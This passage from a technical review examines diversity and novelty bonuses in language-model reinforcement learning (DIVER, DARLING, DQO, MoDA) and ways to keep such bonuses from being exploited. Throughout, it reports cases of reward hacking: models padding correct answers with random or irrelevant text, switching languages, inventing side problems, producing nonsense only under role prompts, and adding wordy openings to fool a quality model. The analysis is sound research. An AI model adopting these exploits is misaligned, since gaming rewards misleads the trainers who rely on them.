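|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2% |
| Constant | 48.2% |
| Linear decline | 48.7% |
| Gradual (cosine) decline | 49.7% |
| High at first, then removed abruptly | 50.6% |

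Dai and colleagues suggest that gradually reducing the bonus weight ω weakened exploration too early. The cancellation is another possible reason. Because ω multiplies every bonus in the group, it drops out of a unanimous group, as λ does. A gradual decline would therefore leave the bonus at full strength in unanimous groups until ω was practically zero, while removing the bonus ends its effect at once. The experiments do not show which explanation is correct.

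Dai and colleagues also found that ordinary GRPO gradually made the model as confident in wrong answers as in right ones. With the surprise bonus, the model stayed more confident in its right answers throughout training, even though rewarding surprise might seem to discourage confidence altogether.

### Surprise under a frozen model

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, measured surprise with a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, so the standard for what counts as unusual stays the same as the policy changes. Most of the tokens in their policy's answers, which were about 25,000 tokens long, were predictable, and the average surprise hardly differed between answers to the same prompt. They therefore averaged only the 100 most surprising tokens in each answer, which made the differences more than ten times as large.

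Only correct answers could earn the bonus:

bonus = 0.1 × (answer's surprise − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation come from the correct answers to the same prompt, and the program limits the fraction to between −2 and 2.

They trained a model with seven billion parameters on logic puzzles and tested it on 100 hard mathematics problems. Pass@32 was 23% before reinforcement learning, 29% after it without the bonus and 36% with the bonus. Pass@1 hardly differed (2.8% and 3.2%). According to a classifier that labeled the steps in each answer, training without the bonus cut the number of tentative hypotheses by about 70% and the number of abandoned approaches by about 80%. The bonus restored some of the tentative hypotheses and all of the abandoned approaches.

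The percentages make the improvement look more certain than it is. The model with the bonus solved 16 problems that the model without it missed, but missed 9 that the other model solved. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time.

Before the full training runs, Maniparambil and colleagues compared several bonuses in smaller runs with two puzzles and shorter answers. An entropy bonus and the novelty bonus both reached a best pass@32 of 28.0%. The entropy run peaked at step 5 and then degraded, while the novelty run remained stable through step 20. They point out that an entropy bonus pushes the whole distribution towards uniformity, which affects good and bad choices alike. The only run without a bonus in this comparison was full-scale and reached 29.0%, so the comparison doesn't show whether either bonus helped in the small runs.

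The formula limits the bonus to 0.2, which they describe as at most 20% of the maximum base reward. But this limit applies before the training method, GSPO, compares the answers. GSPO is related to GRPO and also scores answers relative to their group. If eight correct answers differ only in their bonus, dividing by the spread of their rewards magnifies those differences, as it does in GRPO.

Using only the 100 most surprising tokens also reduces the padding needed to raise the bonus. In a 25,000-token answer, 100 random words would barely change the overall average, but they could fill the entire list from which the program calculates the bonus.

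### Rewarding different words and formulas

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DIVER, which rewards an answer for differing from the others in its group. The paper tried two measures of difference, one for words and one for formulas.

The word measure uses BLEU, a score for n-gram overlap developed to evaluate translations. An answer's diversity is its average 1 − BLEU against each of the other answers. BLEU measures the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the other text, and lowers the score if the answer is the shorter of the two. A difference in length alone can therefore earn the bonus. If an answer contains all of another answer plus an equal amount of unrelated text, only about half its n-grams match, so its diversity is about 0.5. If it is only the first half of the other answer, all its n-grams match,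 but the penalty for shortness reduces BLEU to 0.37, so its diversity is 0.63.

The formula measure is the share of an answer's formulas that appear in no other answer:

formula diversity = formulas found only in this answer / all formulas in this answer

An answer with five formulas, two of them unique, scores 0.4. Adding five irrelevant formulas that no other answer contains raises the score to 0.7. The program compares formulas as strings of characters, so writing y + x instead of x + y can also make a formula count as new.

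Hu and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 mathematics model with seven billion parameters, using groups of eight answers. They started the diversity weight λ at 0.1, lowered it during training, and capped the diversity score at 0.65. The table compares DIVER, using both measures, with three other methods. The last two columns give the diversity of the trained models' answers.

| Method | Six mathematics tests | Three other tests | Word diversity | Formula diversity |
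|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a looser limit on updates, no bonus | 40.7 | 55.2 | 0.805 | 0.575 |
| Entropy-RL, which counters the fall in entropy | 41.8 | 56.0 | 0.549 | 0.294 |
| Training on pass@k | 41.5 | 55.3 | 0.441 | 0.200 |
| DIVER | 43.1 | 58.8 | 0.702 | 0.477 |

DIVER was the most accurate. Its advantage on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, was larger when the models had 32 attempts. Its pass@32 was 48.9%, compared with 42.2% for the best of the others. The word measure alone gave 42.3 on the mathematics tests, and the formula measure alone gave 43.0.

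The method without a bonus produced more diverse answers than DIVER by both measures. Two embedding-based measures ranked the four methods in the same order, which Hu and colleagues take as evidence that their measures capture meaning. However, rambling or mistaken answers could raise all four measures, and the comparison covers only four methods. The table still suggests that a higher diversity score does not reliably indicate better reasoning, and that DIVER's improvement depended on which answers earned the bonus.

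### Four ways to give the bonus

Hu and colleagues tested this last point by giving the diversity bonus to correct answers only, to wrong answers only, to all answers, or to all answers with a penalty for length. When all answers or only wrong ones could earn the bonus, answers became far longer and test accuracy fell severely. The length penalty stopped the growth but did not restore accuracy. The model did well only when the bonus was limited to correct answers, a form of quality gate that Hu and colleagues call conditional shaping.

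The growth in length fits the way BLEU works. When an answer is longer than the others in its group, a smaller share of its text overlaps with theirs, so it scores as more diverse. Once the others are longer too, an answer must be longer still to keep that advantage.

The fall in accuracy is harder to explain from the rewards themselves. If the four runs used DIVER's usual weight of 0.1, no wrong answer could have outscored a right one, because a wrong answer earns at most 0.1 and a right one at least 1. The likely cause is that λ cancels out. On a hard problem, all eight answers may be wrong, and their rewards are then 0.1 × d. Dividing by the spread removes the 0.1, so the group trains the model on diversity alone. A length penalty would change the kind of diversity rewarded on these problems, but would not make the answers correct. With the quality gate, all eight rewards are zero and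 the group has no effect.

The cancellation may also explain why test scores changed little when they varied λ, a result they interpret as robustness. In groups where every answer is correct, λ should make no difference.

### Does DIVER leave the best policy unchanged?

Hu and colleagues also present their bonus as potential-based shaping. They state a theorem that, for any constant weight λ, the best policy with the bonus is also the best policy without it. The potential of a partly written answer is its diversity d, so with a discount factor of γ, the shaping rewards over an answer of T tokens add up to

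total bonus = γ^T × d(finished answer) − d(prompt) = γ^T × d(finished answer)

The prompt has zero diversity because all answers in the group share it, so the potential starts at zero. But for episodes that end, the 1999 shaping theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same only if the final potential is also zero. Here the final potential is the entire bonus, so the guarantee does not apply.

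One counterexample has λ = 2, γ = 1, a right answer with a diversity of 0.2 and a wrong answer with a diversity of 0.9.

| Answer | Task reward | With DIVER's total bonus | With the final potential set to zero | With the bonus for correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, diversity 0.2 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Wrong, diversity 0.9 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |

With DIVER's total bonus, the wrong answer scores higher than the right one, which contradicts the theorem. Setting the final potential to zero restores the correct order, but diversity then adds nothing to the total reward.

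The mistake in the proof is at the last step. The proof subtracts λ × diversity from the value of every state, including the finished answer. No reward can follow a finished answer, so its value must be zero with or without the bonus. The subtraction is valid for the finished answer only if its diversity is also zero.

The quality gate, which is not part of the theorem, gives a wrong answer 0 and a right one at least 1, whatever the weight λ. This protects correctness for single answers, but a policy can still earn more by being less accurate overall. Suppose one method of solving a problem works 90% of the time and always looks the same, with a diversity of 0, while another works 80% of the time and has a diversity of 0.65. With λ = 2, the first method has an expected reward of 0.9 and the second has 0.8 × (1 + 1.3) = 1.84.

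DIVER's actual settings limit how much accuracy a policy can lose by pursuing the bonus. With a weight of 0.1 and a cap of 0.65, a correct answer earns at most 1.065, so the policy with the highest expected reward must be at least 1/1.065, or about 94%, as accurate as the most accurate policy. This bound applies to the rewards as DIVER defines them, before they are divided by their spread. In unanimous groups, that division cancels the small weight on which the bound depends.

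### Padding after a correct answer

The gate checks only whether the final answer is correct, so an answer padded with random text can still pass. Suppose all eight answers to a problem give the same correct solution, and one of them continues with an equal amount of random text. Its word diversity rises from zero to about 0.5, while that of the other seven rises to only about 0.09, because each now differs from one answer in seven. Since all eight are correct, λ cancels, and training raises the probability of padding as strongly as it would normally raise the probability of a correct solution. Chen and colleagues saw a model learn this kind of padding under a different diversity bonus.

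The cap of 0.65 gives some protection, because an answer that has reached it gains nothing from further padding. If every answer in the group has reached it, the bonus no longer distinguishes between them. The trained model's answers had an average word diversity of 0.702, so many of them were probably above the cap. But an answer that reaches 0.65 through random words gets the same bonus as one that reaches it through a new method.

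A trainer could calculate diversity from only the first part of each answer, so text added at the end would earn no bonus. For a different purpose, Hu and colleagues tried using only the first 200, 500 or 1,000 tokens of answers that were usually 1,600 tokens or longer, and accuracy was lower than with complete answers. A model could also move the padding to the beginning.

A model can also make its wording unusual without padding, by paraphrasing each sentence or renaming every variable. A reward for varied n-grams led one model to switch languages, which changes almost every word of a solution but not the method.

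## 2025–2026: language models rewarded for different meanings

In 2025 and 2026, researchers trained language models with bonuses for responses that differ in meaning, as judged by classifiers or embeddings. Translating a solution changes almost every word but not the method, so such a bonus should not reward it. The bonus also gives a model little reason to paraphrase, but it can still reward irrelevant text, because that text differs in meaning.

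### Counting the answers that differ

Li and colleagues call their method DARLING. The policy writes eight answers to each prompt, and a classifier judges whether each pair of answers is equivalent. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it, and its reward is

reward = quality × diversity

Suppose a group has four answers to a mathematics problem, and quality is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

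| Answer | Quality | Diversity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, by algebra | 1 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| Correct, by the same algebra | 1 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| Correct, by geometry | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, by a third method | 0 | 1 | 0 |

DARLING multiplies the correctness reward by a diversity factor, so a wrong answer gets nothing however unusual it is. DIVER also limits its bonus to correct answers, but it always gives them a reward of at least 1, whereas DARLING gives common ones less. If seven of eight answers are correct and equivalent, and the eighth is wrong, each correct answer differs from only one of the other seven and gets 1/7. After subtracting the group's mean, the correct answers have an advantage of 0.02 and the wrong one −0.125. Without the diversity factor, these would be 0.125 and −0.875, so the factor makes the push towards correctness seven times weaker.

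Multiplying quality by diversity also works as intended only if quality scores are positive. If a poor answer had a quality of −2, a diversity of 1 would leave its reward at −2, while a diversity of 0.2 would raise it to −0.4. Training would then favor poor answers that resemble the others.

Li and colleagues also tried adding the two scores after putting them on the same scale. The results were similar, and they chose multiplication because it needs no weight.

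For ordinary requests, they trained the classifier on 1,000 of the hand-labeled pairs from *NoveltyBench*. It agreed with people on 78% of 100 further pairs, more often than GPT-4o did when asked directly. For mathematics they had no human labels, so Llama-3.3-70B judged whether two solutions used different strategies. A classifier trained on those judgments agreed with Llama on 89% of 200 new pairs. This figure measures how well the classifier imitates Llama, which may be wrong about what makes two solutions different.

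The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The length-adjusted win rate comes from AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4o compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4-turbo.

| Reward used in training | Distinct answers out of ten | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Quality | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| Quality × new four-word runs | 3.59 | 53.8% |
| Quality × different meanings (DARLING) | 5.49 | 55.2% |

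Training on quality alone removed more than half of the distinct answers. DARLING kept about as many as the starting model had, and its answers won more comparisons. With the larger Llama-3.3-70B, the number of distinct answers rose from the starting model's 2.95 to 4.26.

The count of distinct answers is not an independent test, however, because it comes from *NoveltyBench*'s own classifier, which learned from the same human labels as DARLING's and may make the same mistakes. The score also seems to overstate the variety in some of the printed examples. When asked to name one shop for a leather wallet and give no explanation, the 70B model had answered "Amazon" four times. After training it named Fossil, Coach and, twice, Bellroy, each with a paragraph of reasons. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ, but the second would be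 of little use to someone who wanted another shop.

When asked to pick a number, the trained model gave 53, 73, 67 and 53. It had previously given 53 every time. Three of the four answers included a claim that the number came from a cryptographic random-number generator, which a language model doesn't have unless someone connects it to one. These invented explanations made the answers longer and more varied, but not more useful.

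### Replacing the classifier with word overlap

Li and colleagues tested whether the classifier was necessary by replacing its score with the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appear in no other answer in the group. On ordinary requests, this preserved less variety of meaning but did little harm to quality. In mathematics, the model often exploited the new score.

Sometimes the model wrote in another language. At other times it solved the problem and then commented on its difficulty. After correctly solving one geometry problem, it described which part had felt "fuzzy", what it had learned, and how hard the question would be in a contest. These remarks share few four-word sequences with other solutions, and the checker ignores them.

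The table gives average results for Qwen3-4B on four sets of competition problems.

| Reward used in training | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 23.40% | 53.42% |
| Correctness × new four-word runs | 22.49% | 54.46% |
| Correctness × different strategies (DARLING) | 26.91% | 61.04% |

The word-based bonus made the model slightly less accurate on a single attempt and only about one point more accurate with 128 attempts. Three of the four test sets contain just 30 problems, so differences this small are weak evidence. The classifier-based bonus produced a more substantial gain of 7.6 points at pass@128, and a model with 14 billion parameters improved even more, from 60.0% to 70.2%. A program checked these answers, so the improvement doesn't depend on the diversity classifier being right.

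DARLING's largest relative gain was on the hardest set, from the Harvard–MIT tournament, where it raised the 4B model's pass@128 from 26.7% to 39.2%. Training on correctness alone raised it only to 27.1%. This fits the idea that varied attempts help most when the usual method fails.

### How division magnifies a classifier's mistakes

GRPO normally divides each advantage by the spread of the group's rewards. DARLING leaves this step out because dividing by a small spread can magnify the classifier's mistakes. Suppose all eight answers are correct and equivalent, but the classifier wrongly labels one pair as different. If the program scores every pair separately, those two answers get a diversity of 1/7 and the other six get zero.

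The division raises the advantage of the two lucky answers from 0.11 to 1.73, which is more than a correct answer gets in a group where half the answers are right. A single mistake about meaning would then affect training more than a real difference in correctness.

For Llama-3.1-8B, dropping the division raised the number of distinct answers from 3.35 to 5.49 out of ten. The increase was smaller with the word-based bonus (2.79 to 3.59) and with quality alone (2.08 to 2.28). Dropping the division therefore accounts for much of DARLING's advantage in variety.

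In mathematics, Li and colleagues tested the change only in training without a bonus, where it made almost no difference (23.40% and 23.50% at pass@1). That result does not show whether the division is harmless when a diversity score gives correct answers unequal rewards.

### Rewarding the volume of a group

Chen and colleagues use embeddings in place of a classifier. Their method, DQO, scores the whole group by the determinant of its similarity matrix L, which is the squared volume that the embeddings span:

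group reward = sum of qualities + α × log det(L + I)

The weight α sets how much diversity counts. The identity matrix I adds 1 to each diagonal entry of L. Without it, two identical answers would make the determinant zero and its logarithm minus infinity.

The change also makes the bonus more tolerant of duplicates. The table applies it to the invented answers about saving water. The similarity is 0 between the two repeated ideas, 0.4 between any two of the four ideas, and 0.1 between any two copies with random tails.

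| Four answers | Average distance | log det(L + I) |
|---|---|---|
| One idea, in the same words each time | 0 | 1.61 |
| Two ideas, each given twice | 0.67 | 2.20 |
| Four ideas | 0.60 | 2.57 |
| One idea with four random tails | 0.90 | 2.76 |

Unlike average distance, the determinant scores four ideas higher than two repeated ones, but it still scores the random tails highest.

If every answer received the group's whole diversity score, GRPO would cancel it by subtracting the group's mean. DQO gives each answer the group's score with that answer minus the score without it. Chen and colleagues introduced this step to make training less noisy. In a group of four, each answer receives 0.22 if all four are identical and 0.69 if all four are unrelated.

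They first tried the bonus on a simple request to recommend a city to visit and give a reason. They trained one model on quality alone, one with average distance as the bonus, and one with the determinant as the bonus, then sampled each 100 times.

| Bonus | Cities recommended | Most frequent cities | Effective number of cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Tokyo 97, New York 3 | 1.1 |
| Average distance | 4 | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37 | 3.0 |
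| Determinant | 11 | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19 | 4.6 |

With average distance, two cities made up 85 of the 100 recommendations. This measure rewards that kind of clustering. The determinant produced eleven cities, but seven of them came up only once. The effective number of cities, calculated from the entropy of the recommendations, gives less weight to such rare cities. By that measure, the determinant improved on average distance by about half.

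### A correct answer followed by something else

Unlike the cities task, GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has correct answers. Chen and colleagues first combined the diversity bonus with a simple check of the final answer. The model learned to solve the problem and then add random or irrelevant text.

In one printed example, the model correctly answers 110 to a question about a girl's gold and silver coins, then starts on an unrelated multiple-choice question about powers of five. The second question carries no penalty and moves the response's embedding away from those of other solutions.

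Chen and colleagues tried to repair this by multiplying the diversity score by the similarity between the response and the prompt. Adding text about powers of five to an answer about coins should then reduce the bonus. The model began adding text that superficially resembled the prompt. After working out how many hours Bobby spends on breaks, it invented a new problem about Bobby's dog, with its own calculation and answer. The dog problem was similar enough to the prompt to keep the similarity score high, and different enough from other responses to raise the diversity score.

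The repair failed because text can be relevant to the prompt without helping to answer it. A classifier for meaning could have the same weakness if it compared complete responses, since a solution followed by a story about a dog contains information that a plain solution lacks.

Chen and colleagues then replaced the check with a learned quality model that scores the whole response, and they report that the padding disappeared. With the bonus, the model solved 76.3% of the problems on its first attempt and 91.2% within ten attempts. Without the bonus, it solved 76.8% and 87.9%, respectively. A competing method that rewards unlikely answers produced far more varied wording than either but solved only 80.4% within ten attempts.

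This remedy replaces an exact test with one that covers the whole response. Learned quality models can also be fooled, which is why Li and colleagues avoided relying on *NoveltyBench*'s quality score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that needing such a model limits the method in reasoning tasks, where trainers commonly check the final answer instead.

A learned quality model doesn't protect quality either if the bonus is too strong. Chen and colleagues varied the scale of the identity matrix on Dolly, a set of general instructions. At α = 1, reducing the matrix to a tenth of its full scale lowered average quality from 6.56 to 3.44 and raised the share of distinct four-word sequences from 0.69 to 0.96.

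This may be because the bonus could now outweigh almost any difference in quality. In the formula for a group of four, multiplying the identity matrix by 0.1 raises the difference in bonus between an unrelated answer and a duplicate from 0.47 to 2.12. Chen and colleagues had scaled quality so that its highest observed value was about 1. Halving α reduces the difference in bonus to 1.06, and quality then fell only slightly, from 6.47 to 6.04.

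### Different nonsense in each run

A diversity score can also rise when a model produces nonsense, if the nonsense varies in the right place. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, studied conversations in which three copies of a language model talk to one another with no set topic. They embedded the text from every ten rounds and used two main measures:

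- within-run diversity: the distance between the current text and the first ten rounds of the same conversation
- cross-run diversity: the average distance between separate conversations at the same stage

Over 1,000 rounds, the models kept using new words but stayed close to where they had started. The average distance between the last 500 rounds and the first ten was 0.192. The researchers then tried 13 kinds of intervention, including different prompts, mixtures of models, and random interruptions.

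In one study, researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model using reinforcement learning with a diversity reward, an approach inspired by DARLING and a related method. Of the interventions they tested, only this one significantly raised cross-run diversity after correction for multiple comparisons. But they found in the transcripts that the trained model had fallen into repetitive and often nonsensical sequences, which differed from one run to the next.

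Suppose one conversation only repeats the word "door", another "seven" and a third "blue". Cross-run diversity is high because the conversations differ widely in meaning, but within-run diversity is zero because nothing changes within each one. Kong and colleagues saw the same combination. Within-run diversity did not reliably improve, and the trained model soon stopped using new words. Measuring only the distance between runs would have made the training look successful.

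Random sampling had almost the opposite result. The table shows what happened when they raised the temperature from 0 to 2.

| Model | Size of vocabulary | Within-run diversity | Cross-run diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 36 times as large | 0.15 to 0.02 | 0.45 to 0.02 |
| GPT-4-mini | 21 times as large | 0.11 to 0.03 | 0.27 to 0.04 |

At a temperature of 2, the models wrote a mixture of word fragments, code and several languages. This text varied greatly from word to word, but its measured diversity of meaning nearly vanished. This is probably because each measurement covers ten rounds of text, and over that length different jumbles of random words have similar overall embeddings, whereas texts that each repeat a different word have distinct ones. In tests by Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, single nonsensical sentences had scored as more diverse than ordinary ones. Whether nonsense scores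 as diverse therefore depends on how much text is measured as well as on the embeddings.

Within-run diversity was generally highest at intermediate temperatures, so raising the temperature did not always narrow a conversation.

Kong and colleagues checked their embeddings by having GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 rate the similarity of 200 pairs of passages. The ratings fell as the embedding distance grew, with rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.72. But all the passages came from conversations without any intervention, so the check supports the measure on ordinary text and provides little evidence about how it handles the nonsense that the diversity reward produced.

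The experiment is also a narrow test of diversity rewards, covering one implementation on one fairly small model, with three conversations before training and three after. DARLING's gains in mathematics came from a different setting, where a checker could reject nonsense.

### Paying only above a threshold

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduced MoDA, a method that makes quality a condition for earning the diversity bonus even when there is no correct answer to check. The policy answers each prompt six times, each time with a different instruction such as "You are role 1" or "You are role 2". The role numbers come with no description, so any meaning they acquire comes from training. Without a role number, the model is supposed to behave as an ordinary assistant.

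The reward for each answer is

reward = quality term + 100 × gate × distance to the nearest other answer + penalties

The gate is 1 if a learned quality model scores the answer at or above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. To set the threshold, the researchers sample five answers from the original model and calculate

threshold = lowest score + α × (highest score − average score)

Suppose the five answers score 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and α is 0.5. The threshold is 2 + 0.5 × (8 − 5) = 3.5. An answer that scores 3.6 passes, although it is worse than four of the original five. With α = 1, the threshold would be 5, which is the average in this example. Each prompt has its own threshold, so the rule doesn't reject every answer to a hard question or accept every answer to an easy one.

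An answer's distance is half the cosine distance between its embedding and that of the closest of the other five answers. Two identical answers therefore get no bonus, however far they are from the rest. If an answer's cosine similarity to its closest neighbor falls from 0.8 to 0.7, its distance rises from 0.10 to 0.15 and its bonus from 10 to 15.

The quality term has a weight of only 1 and levels off when an answer is well above the threshold. Once an answer passes the gate, diversity can easily add more reward than further improvements in quality. But an answer with a distance of 0.15 loses its 15-point diversity bonus if its quality drops just below the threshold, so the gate gives the policy a strong incentive to keep quality above the threshold.

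The three penalties are for excessive length, answers in the wrong language, and formatting errors, including mentioning the role number. Such superficial changes can increase the distance between embeddings.

### With and without the gate

The researchers compared several versions of the reward on Qwen3-8B. Accuracy in the table is the average over seven standard tests, including mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following. Distance is the average cosine distance between answers to open-ended prompts.

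| Reward used in training | Accuracy without role numbers | Accuracy with role numbers | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Diversity only | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Quality + 1 × diversity | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Quality + 10 × diversity | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Quality + 100 × diversity | 61.6% | 5.4% | 0.970 |
| MoDA | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |
| MoDA with a single role | 69.0% | 69.9% | 0.239 |

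The version rewarded only for diversity gave answers that were, on average, almost as far apart as unrelated answers could be, and it answered about one question in ten correctly. Adding a quality score did not help when diversity had a weight of 10 or 100. With the gate, accuracy was 71.6% at a diversity weight of 100.

The first column does not show the collapse. Without a role number, the models trained with large weights still answered more than 60% of the questions correctly, because they had learned to write nonsense only in the setting that earned the bonus. A trainer who tested them only as ordinary assistants would have missed the problem.

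The role numbers added little. Distance was 0.239 with one role for all six answers, compared with 0.257 for the full method. Giving the original model the role numbers without any training produced a distance of 0.145.

The gate did not stop every exploit. Some models mixed languages and lost quality when the language penalty was too weak. The problem was severe for GLM-4-9B, and the researchers had to raise the penalty sharply. The quality model also gave wordy answers higher scores, and GLM-4-9B learned to open with phrases such as "As a model..." These openings could help an answer pass the gate, which relies on the same quality model.

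On *NoveltyBench*, GLM-4-9B's quality score fell from 4.14 to 2.70 after training. Deleting the openings raised it to 3.30, so the openings account for less than half of the loss.

### Were the varied answers still good?

The main experiments trained Qwen3-8B for longer than the comparison of rewards did, which may explain why MoDA's reported distance is larger in them. The researchers tested the model with and without "thinking" (hidden reasoning before the answer). They trained it on some prompts from Infinite-Chat, a collection of open-ended prompts, and kept others for testing.

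| Qwen3-8B | Distance on Infinite-Chat | Accuracy without role numbers | Distance on *NoveltyBench* | Quality on *NoveltyBench* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off, original | 0.132 | 62.9% | 0.224 | 4.58 |
| Thinking off, MoDA | 0.482 | 73.2% | 0.470 | 5.47 |
| Thinking on, original | 0.136 | 75.8% | 0.258 | 4.90 |
| Thinking on, MoDA | 0.909 | 76.8% | 0.800 | 3.39 |

With thinking off, both variety and quality improved. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 from the original.

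With thinking on, the increase in distance is larger but less convincing. The paper pairs the Infinite-Chat distances with accuracy on the seven standard tests, where the model had no role numbers, so the accuracy figures don't measure the quality of the varied answers. On *NoveltyBench*, which does score the varied answers, quality fell by about 30%. An average distance of 0.909 is also suspiciously high for answers to the same question, which should share at least a topic. Versions of the reward that produced mostly wrong answers had distances only slightly higher than that.

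The gains did not extend to every task. When the model had to propose a new scientific paper based on earlier ones, distance rose only from 0.155 to 0.176 with thinking off, and quality fell from 4.25 to 3.96.

*Forty Shades of Blue* also reports that MoDA did better than DARLING, which had a distance of 0.203 on Infinite-Chat when trained on the same prompts. That comparison favors MoDA, because MoDA was rewarded for embedding distance, while DARLING was rewarded for a classifier's judgments.

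It is unclear whether training and evaluation used the same embedding model. Training used all-MiniLM-L6-v2. For the evaluation distances, the paper refers readers to an appendix that names an embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, only for a separate classifier. If the distances came from the training model, they mainly show that MoDA raised the score it was trained to raise. A second embedding model would be a better test, though it might also treat irrelevant text as different.

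The separate classifier offers a partial check. It was trained on another model's judgments of whether one answer logically implies the other. With thinking off, its score for MoDA on Infinite-Chat rose from 0.400 to 0.472. But its highest score in the comparison of rewards, 0.656, was for the model trained on diversity alone. Two nonsensical answers rarely imply each other, so this classifier, too, counts them as different.

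## 2018–2026: ways to keep a bonus from becoming the goal

Every measure of novelty or diversity described so far rewards some useless behavior, so researchers have also looked for ways to use an imperfect bonus without letting it become the policy's goal. The table compares five strategies.

| Strategy | What it offers | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the bonus fade to zero | Training ends on the task reward alone | The policy has explored enough by then | The bonus runs out before the policy finds anything |
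| Deduct the bonus later in the episode | The best policy stays the same | No bonus depends on later actions | The policy learns too early that the bonus is worthless |
| Put the task first by constraint | The policy gives up little or no task reward | The program can tell how much task reward is achievable | Useless behavior that costs no task reward, such as padding |
| Explore with one policy and act with another | The acting policy never gets the bonus | It can learn from the other's experience | The exploring policy stays in front of the screen |
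| Change the objective | Empty variation earns nothing | The new objective describes what users need | The incentive for variety disappears or favors the wrong answers |

A fading bonus, a deducted bonus and a separate exploring policy all help find a solution, but they don't reward variety in the finished policy. A trainer who wants that variety needs either a different objective or a constraint that allows it.

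### Letting the bonus fade

The simplest approach is to lower the bonus weight during training. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes PIES, which lowers the weight to zero. The rest of training uses only the task reward, so the policy that was best without the bonus is best again.

In the example of the exit and the screen, the exit is worth more than watching the screen only when the bonus's weight is below 1/9. If the weight falls steadily from 1 to 0, watching the screen is the best policy for the first eight-ninths of training. The agent then has only the last ninth to find the exit, when the bonus is too weak to help much.

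A schedule like this ignores what the agent has learned. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied a bonus that fades as the agent gets to know its environment. The agent keeps a set of beliefs about the environment's rules, and the bonus is the information gain:

information gain = uncertainty about the rules before an observation − uncertainty after it

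To plan ahead, the agent needs to estimate this gain before it acts. It can do so by comparing the predictions of all the models that it still considers plausible:

expected gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

Suppose half the models give a probability of 1 that a light will be on and the other half give a probability of 0. The average prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.69, while each model's own prediction has an entropy of zero. The expected gain is the difference, 0.69, and one observation will show which half is wrong. If the light is random and the models have learned this, each predicts 0.5. The entropy of the average prediction and the average entropy of the models' predictions are both 0.69, so the bonus is zero.

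Caron and colleagues prove that the information gain shrinks to zero as data accumulates, so the value of any policy with the bonus approaches its value without the bonus. The proof assumes that the agent's initial beliefs do not rule out the true environment and that the noise follows a bell curve with the same spread everywhere.

The bonus can take a long time to fade. Under further assumptions, it shrinks in proportion to

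n^(−1/(2 + d/α))

where n is the number of observations, d is the number of dimensions in the model's input, and α measures how smooth the environment's rules are. With d = 2 and α = 2, halving the bonus takes eight times as much data. With d = 20, it takes 4,096 times as much. These rates are for data gathered at random, and an agent that chooses its observations well may need less.

Researchers can't calculate information gain exactly for large neural networks, so they usually estimate it from the disagreement between models in an ensemble, which introduces errors. Even an exactly calculated bonus would reward an agent for learning useless things.

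### Deducting the bonus later

The 1999 shaping theorem showed how to add a reward without changing the best policy, but it covers only rewards based on scores attached to states. A curiosity bonus usually also depends on what the agent has done before. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) found a simple way to convert such a bonus so that it leaves the best policy unchanged. The agent collects the bonus as usual until the last step of the episode, when the program deducts all of it.

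If an episode has N steps and the bonuses are F₀, F₁ and so on, the deduction is

F₀/γ^(N−1) + F₁/γ^(N−2) + … + F_(N−2)/γ

Without discounting, an agent that watches the screen for 200 steps collects 0.5 on each of the first 199 and loses 99.5 on the last, for a total of zero, while the route to the exit is still worth 10. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the deduction grows to about 319, because the method divides each bonus by a power of γ to make up for the delay before deducting it.

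The method can handle bonuses that depend on history because the agent cannot change its past. From any point in the episode, part of the deduction cancels the bonuses still to come, and the rest offsets bonuses the agent has already received. The agent's next action therefore cannot change the net effect. This argument fails if a bonus depends on later actions, as some measures of an agent's influence over its future do.

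If every bonus is later deducted, it can guide the agent only until the agent learns to expect the deduction. Forbes and colleagues made the deduction come long after the bonus so that the agent would take longer to learn this. But the agent may first learn that the end of an episode is bad, and the end is where the exit is. So they also tried subtracting the average bonus at every step, which makes the usual deduction close to zero. A more general version deducts each bonus after a fixed number of steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes first.

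They tested these versions in a small grid world where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus for the nth visit to a square was 0.025/n, and the discount factor γ was 0.995. Standing still for one step on a newly reached square earned 0.0125, while delaying the goal by one step reduced the discounted reward for reaching it by at most 0.005, so the agent could gain by waiting.

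| Bonus | Training steps until it reached the goal reliably | Steps per episode afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 634.8 |
| Ordinary | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Deducted at the end | Never | 634.7 |
| Deducted at the end, average subtracted | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Deducted after 10 steps | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
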